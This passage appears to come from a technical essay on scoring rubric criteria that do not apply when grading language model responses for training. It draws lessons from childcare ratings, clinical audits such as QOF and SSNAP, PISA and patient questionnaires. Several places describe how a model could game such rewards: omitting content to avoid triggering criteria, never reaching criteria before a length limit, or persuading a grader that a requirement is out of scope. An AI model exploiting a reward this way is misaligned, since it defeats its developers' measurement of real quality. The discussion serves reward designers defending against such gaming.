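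Sometimes the observer can look for other evidence. If nap time falls outside the visit, Wisconsin DCF has the observer check how staff store the cots and linens. If bad weather keeps the children indoors, the observer still considers the outdoor equipment. In these "cannot tell" cases, the notes list something else the observer can check. A rubric author could likewise list other evidence for a grader that has only part of a conversation.

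An item that rarely applies may not belong in a general scale. The Branagh Group's *How do the scales help advance equity across children?* reports that, in early ECERS studies, observers rarely scored the item on provisions for exceptional children because the classrooms had no such children. According to ERSI, ECERS-3 dropped the separate disabilities item because observers could not see many of its indicators, and spread its content across other items. It also dropped the item on greeting and departing, which observers usually could not see.

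### Unexamined indicators and funding

ECERS also has a rule for indicators that the observer does not examine. *Comparing Validity Evidence of Two ECERS-R Scoring Systems*, a University of Washington dissertation on the previous edition, describes the standard method, called stop scoring. The observer works upward through an item's levels and stops at the first one the classroom does not fully meet. Indicators above that level earn nothing, even if the classroom would have met them. This saves time and may reflect the view that a center should not get credit for warm conversation at meals if it neglects basic hygiene.

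The dissertation cites preliminary research by Hofer in which scoring every indicator instead could move 25% of childcare centers above one state's cutoff for extra funding. This effect comes from giving credit for higher-level indicators, not from NA. States tie money to these scores, and 20 states required an environment rating scale in their quality rating systems when the dissertation was written. A cutoff could make even the small differences in the training exercise matter. With a cutoff of 4.40, the classroom would pass if its technology item were dropped and fail if that item got the lowest rating.

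### A separate code for a decision made in advance

The Weikart Center's *Additional Scoring Guidance* (2020) for observers of youth programs separates three cases that ECERS handles with "no" and NA. Observers rate items 1, 3 or 5. They give a 1 when staff should have done something and did not, an X when the situation needed to score the item never arose, and an NS ("not scored") when the organization decided before the visit to leave the item out.

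The tool specifies which items can receive an X and when, and the guidance warns observers not to use X in place of a 1. For example, if no conflict occurs between young people, the observer gives an X to the items on handling conflict. If staff never lead the group in reflecting on an activity, the rating is 1, even if they ran out of time or the program's format made reflection difficult. An online program might choose NS for most items about the physical environment, since participants are not in the same room.

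The average excludes items coded X or NS. A scale with ratings of 5, 3 and 3 and one X scores 11/3, or 3.67. If the observer gave a 1 instead of the X, it would score 12/4, or 3.00. The two codes resemble the two kinds of trigger in a rubric. NS depends on the program's purpose and is fixed before anyone observes the staff, while X depends on what happens in the session, which the staff can influence. Staff who handle conflicts badly get a higher average if none arises, just as a model can raise its score by leaving medicines out of its response. A model has far more chances to learn this, because it gets thousands of scores in training, while staff see only a few assessments.

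Assessors also give an X when they arrive late and do not know whether staff greeted the participants. This weakens the distinction, because an X can mean either that the situation did not arise or that the assessor missed it.

The guidance also sets a minimum amount of evidence for each score. A scale gets no score if fewer than half of its items have ratings, a domain gets none if fewer than half of its scales have scores, and there is no total if fewer than half of the domains have scores. Together, these limits can allow a total based on far less than half of the items. In a tool with four domains, each with four scales of four items, two rated items in each of two scales in each of two domains would be enough for a total, which is 8 of the 64 items, or 12.5%. A developer who sets a minimum for a nested rubric should therefore check the share of all criteria as well as the share at each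 level.

### What grading software does with a blank

In Canvas, a common platform for coursework, a teacher can mark an assignment that a student never handed in as excused, which removes it from the total, or as missing, which can carry an automatic zero. If a student scores 80 and 90 on two of three equally weighted assignments, the average is 85 when the third is excused and 56.7 when it is scored as zero.

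A student who averages 85 on two assignments may have no mark for the third because they were ill or because they chose not to do it. The missing mark should lower the average only in the second case. The student can't safely be left to decide whether to be excused, because anyone who expected to score below 85 on the third assignment would gain from it. A teacher can ask for a doctor's note, but a rubric scorer usually has only the response, which doesn't show why the model left something out.

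Rubric software can also give zero credit to work that nobody has judged. According to RCampus' *Unscored rubric criteria*, a criterion may be unscored because the student did not do the work or because the teacher is grading only some of the criteria. The software gives zero points in both cases. If a rubric has five rows worth four points each and the teacher grades only three, a student who earns full marks on all three gets 12/20, or 60%.

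Brightspace, another learning platform, has a command that lets the teacher set every ungraded criterion to either the top or the bottom level of the rubric, according to UCA's university help page *Evaluate assignments using the Rubrics tool*. The command is meant to save time when students have met most of the criteria, since the teacher can fill in full marks and then go back to add feedback. The teacher has to confirm the command, but a full mark entered this way does not by itself show that the teacher considered the criterion.

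The lowest level of a rubric may be worth more than zero points. If a rubric's levels run from 1 to 4, a teacher who gives the lowest level as a minimum mark on five blank rows still awards 5/20, or 25%. In the Brightspace forum thread *Giving a zero score using a rubric*, Susan.T.198 asked how an instructor could give zero to a student who had handed in nothing. The answer was to add a level worth zero points or override the score by hand.

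### "Not observed" in clinical teaching

Medical educators sometimes leave ratings blank because one meeting with a patient rarely calls for every skill. In the mini clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX), a supervisor watches a trainee doctor with a patient, often for 15 to 20 minutes, and rates skills such as taking a history, examining the patient and giving advice. The original American form has a nine-point scale and a "not observed" option for each skill. If the patient came only to discuss a test result, the supervisor can mark the physical examination as "not observed" without lowering the trainee's average.

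Repeated assessments can fill the gaps, but each blank still reduces the evidence about the skill being rated. Suppose a trainee's ratings for physical examination vary between encounters with a standard deviation of 1 point. If eight supervisors rate it, the standard error of the average is 0.35. If four of them choose "not observed", it rises to 0.50. The trainee's average across all skills may hardly change, because the other skills still have eight ratings each. A training program that reports only that average could overlook how little evidence it has about the trainee's physical examinations.

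A supervisor who saw a poor performance can also use "not observed" to avoid recording it. If a trainee deserves ratings of 6, 6, 7 and 3, the average is 5.5. Replacing the 3 with "not observed" raises it to 6.33. A grader who marks an unmet criterion N/A makes the same error, though the supervisor may do it deliberately. "Not observed" should therefore describe the encounter (no examination took place), not the supervisor's confidence in the rating. A program can look for misuse by comparing how often supervisors with similar patients use the option.

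### Questions that students skip or never reach

People who score large tests have to interpret blanks without the help of a teacher who knows the student. They commonly distinguish omitted questions, which the student left blank before answering a later one, from not-reached questions, which form an unbroken run of blanks at the end. An omission suggests the student saw the question and could not or did not want to answer it, while a run of blanks at the end suggests time ran out.

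In 2015, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD runs for 15-year-olds, changed how it treats not-reached questions. Until 2012, it left them out when estimating how difficult each question was, but counted them as wrong when estimating students' proficiency. Since 2015, it has treated them in both steps as if the student had never received them. Omitted questions still count as wrong.

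PISA estimates proficiency with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty, but simple percentages illustrate the effect. Suppose a student gets 21 of the first 30 questions right and does not reach the last ten. The table shows the expected score with and without random guesses on those ten, if each guess has a 25% chance of being right.

| What the student does | Not reached counts as wrong | Not reached is dropped |
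|---|---|---|
| Leaves the last ten blank | 21/40 = 0.525 | 21/30 = 0.700 |
| Guesses all ten | 23.5/40 = 0.588 | 23.5/40 = 0.588 |

Counting not-reached questions as wrong lets students raise their scores by guessing, which gives an advantage to those who know this. If these questions are dropped instead, guessing lowers the score, but students have more reason to work slowly. A student who could answer more questions by speeding up, with some loss of accuracy, may score higher by stopping early. Test designers therefore have a reason to count not-reached questions as wrong if they consider speed part of the skill, and to drop them if they want to measure what students know.

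Counting not-reached questions as wrong instead of dropping them can reverse a ranking. Suppose students in one country typically answer all 40 questions and get 24 right, while those in another reach 32 and get 21 right. The first country leads 0.600 to 0.525 if not-reached questions count as wrong, but trails 0.600 to 0.656 if they are dropped. PISA's published averages for 2012 and 2015 alone cannot show the size of this effect, because PISA also moved most students from paper to computers in 2015 and revised its statistical model.

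A similar question arises in language model training when a response reaches its length limit. If the scorer dropped every criterion that the missing text might have met, the model could raise its score by writing at length about a few criteria and never reaching the rest. Giving those criteria zero credit is safer when the limit is part of the task and the model can learn to plan for it.

### Filling the gap with the person's own mean

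Psychologists often deal with a missing item by proration, which replaces it with the person's mean on the items they completed. For example, an examiner who has scores for nine of the ten subtests in an intelligence test can multiply the sum of the nine scores by 10/9. Some patient questionnaires use the same method.

If the ratings on the A completed items add up to S, and N items are missing, the prorated average is:

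$$\frac{S + N \cdot \frac{S}{A}}{A + N} = \frac{S}{A}$$

This is the same average as dropping the missing items gives, as in the earlier calculation for response X. In the ECERS exercise, proration fills in 4.44 for the technology item, which raises the total to 155.44 and leaves the average at 155.44/35, or 4.44.

The guess is sound if the missing items are, on average, as hard for that person as the completed ones. The dissertation on ECERS scoring reports that three studies, for which it cites Perlman, Zellman and Le (2004), found that a much smaller, randomly chosen set of items gives very similar information to the full scale. This gives some support to proration when items are missing at random, but items are marked NA for a reason, and that reason often concerns one kind of item.

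The next table shows how much this can matter in the training exercise. It leaves out one subscale at a time and recalculates the average, originally 4.44, from the remaining items.

| Subscale left out | Its own average | Average of the remaining items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space and Furnishings | 4.29 | 121/27 = 4.48 | +0.04 |
| Interaction | 5.40 | 124/29 = 4.28 | −0.17 |
| Personal Care Routines | 6.75 | 124/30 = 4.13 | −0.31 |
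| Learning Activities | 3.50 | 116/24 = 4.83 | +0.39 |

Proration works well for furnishings, where the classroom's ratings are close to its overall mean. Leaving out the ten rated learning activities, however, would raise the classroom's average by more than twice the largest gap between ways of treating the technology item. These are practice figures for one classroom, but research on real classrooms also suggests that the items are not interchangeable. *Comparing Validity Evidence of Two ECERS-R Scoring Systems* cites a study by Cassidy and colleagues (2005) in which half of the indicators measured materials, activities and other structural features, and half measured language and interactions. A classroom can have good materials and poor conversation, so its mean on one half may be a poor estimate of its mean on the other.

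Using the mean of only the related items can improve the guess. The technology item belongs to Learning Activities, where the classroom averages 3.50, so filling the gap with that figure gives an overall average of 154.5/35, or 4.41. Statistical models like PISA's estimate each question's difficulty from other students' answers, so the missing questions need not be as hard as the rest. But a blank doesn't show whether the student would have done unusually badly on that question. If weaker students are also slower, or supervisors tend to leave out poor performances, blanks are evidence of lower ability, and any method that ignores this will give scores that are too high.

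## How clinical audit treats cases to which a standard does not apply

A clinical audit compares the care that patients received with a standard, such as an eye examination for everyone who has diabetes. The standard doesn't fit some patients, such as a person who is blind in both eyes and doesn't need the examination, or a person confined to bed who may be unable to get one. The auditor has to decide whether to keep such patients in the denominator. Doctors' pay sometimes depends on this decision, so researchers have been able to study what people do when they can change a denominator themselves.

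An audit measure works like a single rubric criterion applied to many responses, with patients in place of responses.

### Exclusions and exceptions

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency behind the main public health insurance programs in the United States, publishes instructions for building these measures. CMS's *Measure Calculations* (2022) explains the order of steps with an invented measure of eye examinations:

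1. The initial population is every patient aged 65 or over with diabetes.
2. The denominator is the part of that population the measure covers, in this case all of it.
3. Exclusions remove patients who are blind in both eyes, whatever care they received.
4. The numerator counts the remaining patients who had the examination.
5. Exceptions remove patients who did not have it but have an accepted reason, in this case confinement to bed in a place without mobile eye imaging.

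In the example, 150 patients have diabetes, 20 of them are blind, 75 had the examination and 5 qualify for an exception. The rate is:

$$\frac{75}{150 - 20 - 5} = 0.60$$

CMS drops the 25 patients to whom the standard doesn't apply. The full formula also subtracts "numerator exclusions" from the 75, but this measure has none. The other three ways of handling these patients would give different rates for the same care.

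| Treatment of the 25 patients | Rate |
|---|---|
| Drop (the CMS rule) | 75/125 = 0.600 |
| Count as passed | 100/150 = 0.667 |
| Neutral value of one half | 87.5/150 = 0.583 |
| Zero credit | 75/150 = 0.500 |

Exclusions and exceptions are applied at different times. An auditor looks for an exception only after finding that a patient did not get the care. One of the invented patients, Mr. Johnson, is confined to bed in a place without mobile imaging but had the examination anyway, so he counts as a success. The eCQI Resource Center's *Denominator exception*, a US government definition last updated in June 2026, has the same rule and allows exceptions for medical, patient and system reasons.

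Suppose ten of the 130 sighted patients were confined to bed in such places and five of them had the examination. Under the exception rule, the rate is 75/125, or 0.600. If confinement to bed were an exclusion, all ten would drop out of the count and the rate would be 70/120, or 0.583. The exception rule counts a difficult case only when the clinician manages it, so failing at one does not lower the rate.

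A rubric scorer could copy this order by grading every criterion first, then checking whether the unmet ones apply. That would save some calls to the grader, but a wrong N/A could then only raise a score, never lower it, because only unmet criteria could be marked N/A. The order would also reward a response for meeting a requirement that didn't apply. An audit can reasonably credit an eye examination that was hard to arrange, because it is still good care. But if the user is an adult, a response that suggests talking to a parent would earn credit for advice that doesn't help, while the criterion would be excluded for responses that don't suggest it.

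CMS also has a rule for missing entries, the positive evidence principle, under which a patient is left out of a measure only if the record documents a reason. Another invented patient, Mr. Smith, has diabetes, and his chart mentions no blindness, no examination and no confinement to bed. He therefore stays in the denominator and counts as a failure. A grading prompt could adopt the same principle by requiring the grader to cite the fact that makes a criterion inapplicable.

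The raw counts are reported along with the rate. According to a reply on the US government's eCQM Issue Tracker, developers should report the denominator before subtracting exclusions and exceptions, and subtract them only when computing the rate. The report for the eye measure would then show the counts 150, 20, 75 and 5 as well as the rate of 0.60. If the standard applies to nobody in the sample, the rate is 0/0, which CMS records as a null score and accepts as satisfactory reporting.

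CMS's *Testing of Denominator and Numerator Exclusions and Denominator Exceptions* calls for extra scrutiny when a patient's preference can be an exception, because a doctor may be able to influence that preference. Developers should calculate the measure with and without the exception and report how often it occurs. In the eye example, the rate without applying the exceptions would be 75/130, or 0.577, so the five exceptions raise the rate by 0.023.

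### A composite that counts only what applies

The Sentinel Stroke National Audit Programme (SSNAP) measures stroke care in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its 40 indicators are grouped into seven domains, such as specialist assessment and therapy. SSNAP's *Definitions* defines each percentage as a share of the applicable patients, so unsuitable patients are excluded from an indicator's denominator. Some indicators may not apply to a team at all. Since the last quarter of 2024, SSNAP has calculated a team's domain score by adding its indicator scores and dividing by the number of indicators that apply to the team.

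The indicators that apply depend on the team's type. For results that follow a patient through every team, 39 indicators apply to a team that routinely admits new stroke patients, and 19 apply to a non-acute inpatient team. The non-acute team has no score for brain scans on arrival because its patients had them elsewhere. Staff cannot remove an indicator by performing badly on it, but a team's work can add indicators. A team that directly admits at least 20 patients within 24 hours in a quarter gets the same list as a routinely admitting team.

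The fixed list does not make different types of team comparable. The domain on the specialist pathway has four indicators for an admitting team, and two of them also apply to a non-acute team. Suppose an admitting team scores 90 and 100 on the shared indicators and 60 and 70 on the other two. It averages 80, which is level B. A non-acute team with the same 90 and 100 averages 95, which is level A. SSNAP then converts the levels to points, 80 for a B and 100 for an A, so the difference also affects the total score.

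The specialist pathway also counts double in the total. If this means it has a weight of 2 when the domains are averaged, it makes up 2/8 of the total for a team with all seven domains and 2/5 for a non-acute team with four. Each of the two shared indicators is then worth about 6% of an admitting team's total and 20% of a non-acute team's. Dropping criteria within a category and then whole categories can multiply the weight of what remains, so a developer of a nested rubric would need to check the resulting weights.

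SSNAP penalises missing data separately, by reducing a team's total score if the team entered too few of its patients or filled in their records poorly. A team that entered 75% of its patients keeps 85% of its score, and if it also has a compliance score of 85 for its records, it keeps 95% of what remains. Together, these reductions would lower a total of 78 to 63, moving the team from level B to level C. Teams with fewer than 20 patients in a group get no result for that group.

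The compliance score also depends on whether the team recorded a reason when a patient didn't receive a type of care. One SSNAP item, for example, is "Reason for no swallow screen within 4h is known". A team scores well on this item if it records that the patient was unsuitable, and badly if it enters "unknown". This scoring separates "does not apply" from "cannot tell" and gives staff a reason to record which it was.

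The scoring that SSNAP retired in 2024 treated unsuitable patients in three ways within one domain. Thrombolysis, a treatment with a drug that dissolves blood clots, is unsuitable for many stroke patients. Suppose 100 patients all reach a stroke unit within four hours. Thirty are eligible for the drug and 20 of them receive it, while the other 70 have an accepted reason for not receiving it. The old rules, as SSNAP describes them, would give these scores:

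| Indicator | Treatment of the 70 unsuitable patients | Rate | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients given the drug | Zero credit, with the percentage multiplied by 5 | 20/100 | 100 |
| Eligible patients given the drug | Drop | 20/30 | 67 |
| Patients given the drug or with an accepted reason | Count as passed | 90/100 | 90 |

The multiplier in the first row makes up for the zero credit by giving full marks to any hospital that treats at least 20% of its patients. This works if hospitals have similar patients, but a hospital where only 15 of 100 patients are eligible could treat all 15 and still score 75. The current scoring keeps the multiplier on that indicator but also compares each hospital's use of the drug with a target set for that site.

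### When doctors decide who counts

Since 2004, the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) has paid family practices according to the share of patients who meet targets, such as having their blood pressure under control. Practices can exempt a patient from a target. The scheme called this exception reporting, and England now calls it personalised care adjustments.

*Associations between exemption and survival outcomes in the UK's primary care pay-for-performance* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2016) lists nine permitted reasons for exempting a patient. Some are logistical, such as a recent diagnosis. Others are clinical, such as an allergy to the drug, and the rest cover patients who refuse treatment or don't attend. If an exempted patient later meets the target, the patient still counts as a success, as in the CMS rule.

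Practices have a reason to look for exceptions, because exempting a patient who misses a target raises the success rate. If 80 of 100 patients meet the target, treating one more successfully raises the rate from 0.800 to 0.810, while exempting one of the 20 failures raises it to 80/99, or about 0.808. The exemption raises the rate by about four fifths as much as the treatment and may take far less work. In general, if S of A cases pass, removing a failure raises the rate by S/(A − 1) times as much as turning it into a pass.

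Most practices used this freedom sparingly. In the scheme's first year, Doran and colleagues found a median exception rate of 6%, though 1% of practices excluded more than 15% of their patients. The exception rate was the strongest predictor of reported achievement, and a 1% increase in the rate was associated with a 0.31% increase in achievement. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception reporting improves pay performance benefits* summarizes a later study by the same group, published in 2008, which found a median rate of 5.3% and estimated the cost of exceptions at 1.5% of the scheme's cost.

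Practices in the 2008 study made the most exceptions for targets that required a treatment or a result, and the fewest for routine checks. This pattern is consistent with both honest and strategic use of exceptions. An allergy can rule out a drug but not a blood pressure reading, and targets for treatments and results are also harder to meet than targets for checks, which gives practices more reason to avoid them.

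Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, used data on Scottish practices to look for signs of gaming. One practice may have more exceptions than another because its patients are sicker, but differences within a practice are harder to explain that way, because the same doctors are reporting on much the same patients. They report differences in exception rates, both between and within practices, that suggest gaming, as do differences in how much disease practices reported. They conclude that practices changed their denominators as well as their numerators.

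But practices can time exception reporting strategically without reporting false exceptions. In an interview for *Reasons for exception reporting*, one doctor described checking the practice's figures for high blood pressure and finding that it had already met the target. The practice then saw no need to identify the patients who qualified for an exception because they were already on maximum treatment. A practice below the target would have had a reason to find them. Its exception rate would be higher even if both practices had the same share of such patients and reported truthfully.

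Later work followed individual patients. Kontopantelis and colleagues examined records from 2006 to 2012 for about 2.5 million people at 644 practices. Of the patients exempted from diabetes targets, 48% met the standard anyway, and this share ranged from 8% to 80% across indicators. A high share could mean that practices granted exemptions too freely, or that patients who had refused care changed their minds, with or without pressure from the practice.

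Exempted patients were more likely to die in the following year. After adjustment for age, recorded illnesses and other factors, the risk was 37% higher for patients with a clinical exemption and 20% higher for those who had refused care. Doctors may have correctly picked out patients too frail for the standard treatment, or exempted patients may have received worse care, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a score that drops these patients leaves out a group with a higher risk of death.

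Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, looked at 37 indicators in 8,229 English practices in 2008–9 and found a median exception rate of 2.7%, and only 0.44% for patients who had refused. More recently, *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* compared practices that stayed in the scheme with practices that left it. Those that left had lower exception rates, and the gap in achievement narrowed when the researchers included exceptions in the scores. Some of the apparent advantage of staying in therefore came from leaving excepted patients out of the denominator. The data could not show how many of the exceptions had a sound clinical reason.

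Doran and colleagues defended the system in their 2008 study. Without exceptions, a patient who can't take a drug lowers the practice's score, so the practice has a reason to turn such patients away or prescribe the drug anyway. They argued that exceptions protect patients from unsuitable treatment and make doctors more willing to accept the scheme. Given the low median rate and the modest cost, that defense seems sound for most practices, though it is little help in judging the 1% with very high rates.

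*Mind the gap* (2008) accepts that there are good clinical reasons for exempting patients but objects to combining exemptions with a lenient target. If full payment requires treating 90% of the patients who are not exempt, a practice that exempts 10% can earn it by treating 81% of all its patients. The paper argues that the upper target should be 100% once unsuitable patients are excluded. Similarly, if a developer keeps only responses that score at least 0.90 and chose that cutoff to allow for criteria that don't apply, the cutoff is too lenient when the scorer has already dropped those criteria.

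Researchers can also put exempted patients back into the calculation. *Effect of social deprivation on blood pressure monitoring and control in England* divides by every patient on the disease register, so exempted patients get no credit unless they met the target. Practices would not want to be paid on that basis, but as a second figure it shows what share of all patients on the register met the target.

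### Averaged, pooled and all-or-none scores

A composite of several standards can combine cases in different ways, and the results diverge when the number of applicable standards varies from patient to patient. Suppose one patient needs one kind of care and gets it, while another needs five kinds and gets two. Averaging each patient's score gives (1/1 + 2/5)/2, or 0.70. Pooling both patients' needs gives 3 met out of 6, or 0.50. An all-or-none measure counts only patients who got everything they needed, so it gives 1/2, also 0.50.

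Averaging weights patients equally, while pooling does so for opportunities. MDinteractive's *MIPS measures multiple performance rates* gives a US example of a clinician who prescribes heart drugs to 18 of 20 patients in one group and 24 of 30 in another. Pooling gives 42/50, or 0.84, and averaging the two rates gives 0.85. The results are close because the groups are similar in size and performance.

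They can also rank two models differently on a test with rubrics of different lengths. In this example, two criteria apply to the first prompt and ten to the second:

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Averaged | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2/2 | 5/10 | 0.75 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Second model | 1/2 | 8/10 | 0.65 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

The average is the better summary if the developer cares equally about every prompt. It also matches GRPO, which gives each response its own score. Pooling suits questions about requirements, such as how often the model gives a caution when one applies.

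Pooling has a trap when a model influences which criteria apply. Suppose two models face an easy conditional criterion and a hard one, and the first model triggers the hard one more often:

| Model | Easy criterion | Hard criterion | Pooled | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 19/20 = 0.95 | 48/80 = 0.60 | 67/100 = 0.67 | 0.775 |
| Second model | 72/80 = 0.90 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 82/100 = 0.82 | 0.700 |

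The first model is better at both, yet its pooled score is lower by 0.15. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Calculating a rate for each criterion and then averaging the rates, as SSNAP does within a domain, avoids it, but gives a criterion with three applicable cases as much weight as one with 300.

Nolan and Berwick argued for all-or-none measures in 2006, and SSNAP now includes one. It counts patients who see a nurse within four hours, an occupational therapist and a physiotherapist within 24 hours, and a speech therapist within 72 hours, and who agree rehabilitation goals within five days. SSNAP's list of applicable indicators refers to "all relevant therapists", so a patient who doesn't need speech therapy presumably isn't counted as a failure for not getting it.

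As with an all-or-nothing rubric reward, the score is the same whether the auditor drops the unneeded parts or counts them as passed, provided at least one part applies. But it still depends on how many parts a patient needs. If a hospital delivers each part on time 90% of the time and the parts are independent, a patient who needs two parts has a 0.81 chance of getting both, and a patient who needs five has a 0.59 chance of getting them all. A hospital whose patients need more kinds of care will therefore score lower for the same quality of work. Similarly, a model trained with an all-or-nothing reward would do best to trigger as few conditional criteria as it could.

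### A questionnaire that scores "not relevant" as zero

Patients also sometimes have to judge whether a question applies. The Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI) asks ten questions about how a skin disease has affected the past week, including work, sport and personal relationships. According to *Investigation of the Relationship between the Disease Severity and Quality of Life*, "very much" scores 3 points, "a lot" 2, "a little" 1, and "not at all" 0. "Not relevant" also scores 0. The total ranges from 0 to 30, with higher scores meaning a greater effect on the patient's life.

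Eight of the ten questions in the Dermatology Life Quality Index offer "not relevant" as an answer, according to *Rasch analysis holds no brief for the use of the Dermatology Life*. *A Rasch model analysis of two interpretations of ‘not relevant’ responses* reports that between 22.1% and 48.0% of patients with psoriasis, a chronic skin disease, give that answer at least once. The odds of doing so were higher for women, people with less education, people who were single, widowed or divorced, and people who were unemployed or disabled.

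A zero here means that the disease had no effect, which is the best possible result, so the scoring in effect counts an irrelevant question as passed. But guidelines use the DLQI to help decide who qualifies for stronger drugs, and a person without a job can't report that psoriasis disrupted their work, so the question about work can never help them qualify. Whether an inapplicable item helps or hurts the patient depends on whether high or low scores bring the benefit.

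The DLQI-R, where R stands for "relevant", rescales the total to the questions that apply. If the answers add up to S and n questions are not relevant, the score is:

$$\text{DLQI-R} = S \cdot \frac{10}{10 - n}$$

This is proration, so it assumes the disease would have affected the patient's work or sport about as much as it affected the rest of their life.

*Factors associated with worsened clinical symptoms of psoriasis* treats a total above 10 as moderately to severely impaired quality of life. With that cutoff, the two versions disagree for patients whose original total lies just below it:

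| Questions marked "not relevant" | Original totals that move above 10 | Rescaled score at the lowest of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 9 or 10 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 10 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 7 to 10 | 11.7 |

A patient with two irrelevant questions and a total of 9 would be below the cutoff under the original rule but above it under the DLQI-R. Treatment decisions also depend on the severity of the disease itself, so the change may not determine who gets a drug. Like other scores, a rescaled score is less reliable when it rests on few items. A patient who marked all eight optional questions as not relevant and scored a total of 3 on the other two would have a DLQI-R of 15, and two answers are weak evidence for a score that high.

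The psoriasis study that uses the cutoff of 10 also scores an unanswered question as 0, so a question the patient overlooked gets the same score as "it had no effect on me" or "this isn't part of my life". Switching later to the DLQI-R requires the original answers, because they can't be recovered from the totals. Similarly, a developer who stores only total rubric scores would have to grade every response again to apply a new rule, whereas stored verdicts would let them recompute the old scores.

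### What carries over to rubric rewards

The first thing to borrow is a clear rule on who decides that a criterion doesn't apply. In the QOF, the practice that receives the money also reports the exceptions, and the evidence of strategic use comes from that scheme. In SSNAP, a table set by the audit determines which indicators apply to each type of team. A rubric usually has a separate grader, which is safer than letting the model decide which criteria apply to its response. The model can still influence the grader through what it writes. For example, a response might claim that medicines are outside its scope, and a grader could accept this as grounds for marking N/A on an unconditional criterion that requires a medicine. With a list of accepted reasons for each criterion, like the nine in the QOF, the grader could check the claim against the list.

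Applying the timing of audit decisions to rubric rewards takes more care. Auditors define exclusions without reference to the care a patient got, so exclusions correspond to cases where the prompt determines whether a criterion applies. Exceptions come after a failure, and they make sense for a doctor who tried and met an obstacle. A language model writing a response seldom meets such an obstacle, but an agent might, for example when a website it needs is down. An exception for a "system reason" would then be fair, as long as the scorer confirms the outage from its own records instead of from the agent's account.

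CMS advises testing a measure with and without its exceptions, and developers can apply this almost unchanged when logging rubric scores. In the earlier group of 16 responses, seven recommended a medicine and three of those gave the dose limit. A developer could report a pass rate of 3/7 (0.43) for the seven applicable responses, 3/16 (0.19) if the other nine get zero credit, and 12/16 (0.75) if they count as passed. With a spread this wide, the rule for inapplicable cases may be influencing training more than the model's handling of medicines is. If the three figures were close together, the choice of rule would hardly matter for that criterion.

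Publishing exception rates can restrain doctors, who may have to explain an unusual figure to colleagues or to whoever pays them. A model in training is affected only by the reward, so a log of N/A verdicts is useful only if a person reads it and changes the scoring rule or the rubric.

The main argument for exceptions in medicine is also weaker for rubric rewards. Without exceptions, practices might avoid difficult patients who would lower their scores, but a model does not choose its prompts. A response-dependent trigger also differs from an allergy or a patient's refusal because the model chooses what to recommend. Each exemption also changes a rubric score more, because a rubric has far fewer criteria than a practice has patients. Exempting one failure among 100 patients raised the practice's rate by 0.008, while wrongly dropping one failed criterion out of five raised a response's score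 by 0.15 in the earlier example. An error rate that an auditor could ignore may therefore change which response a model learns from.
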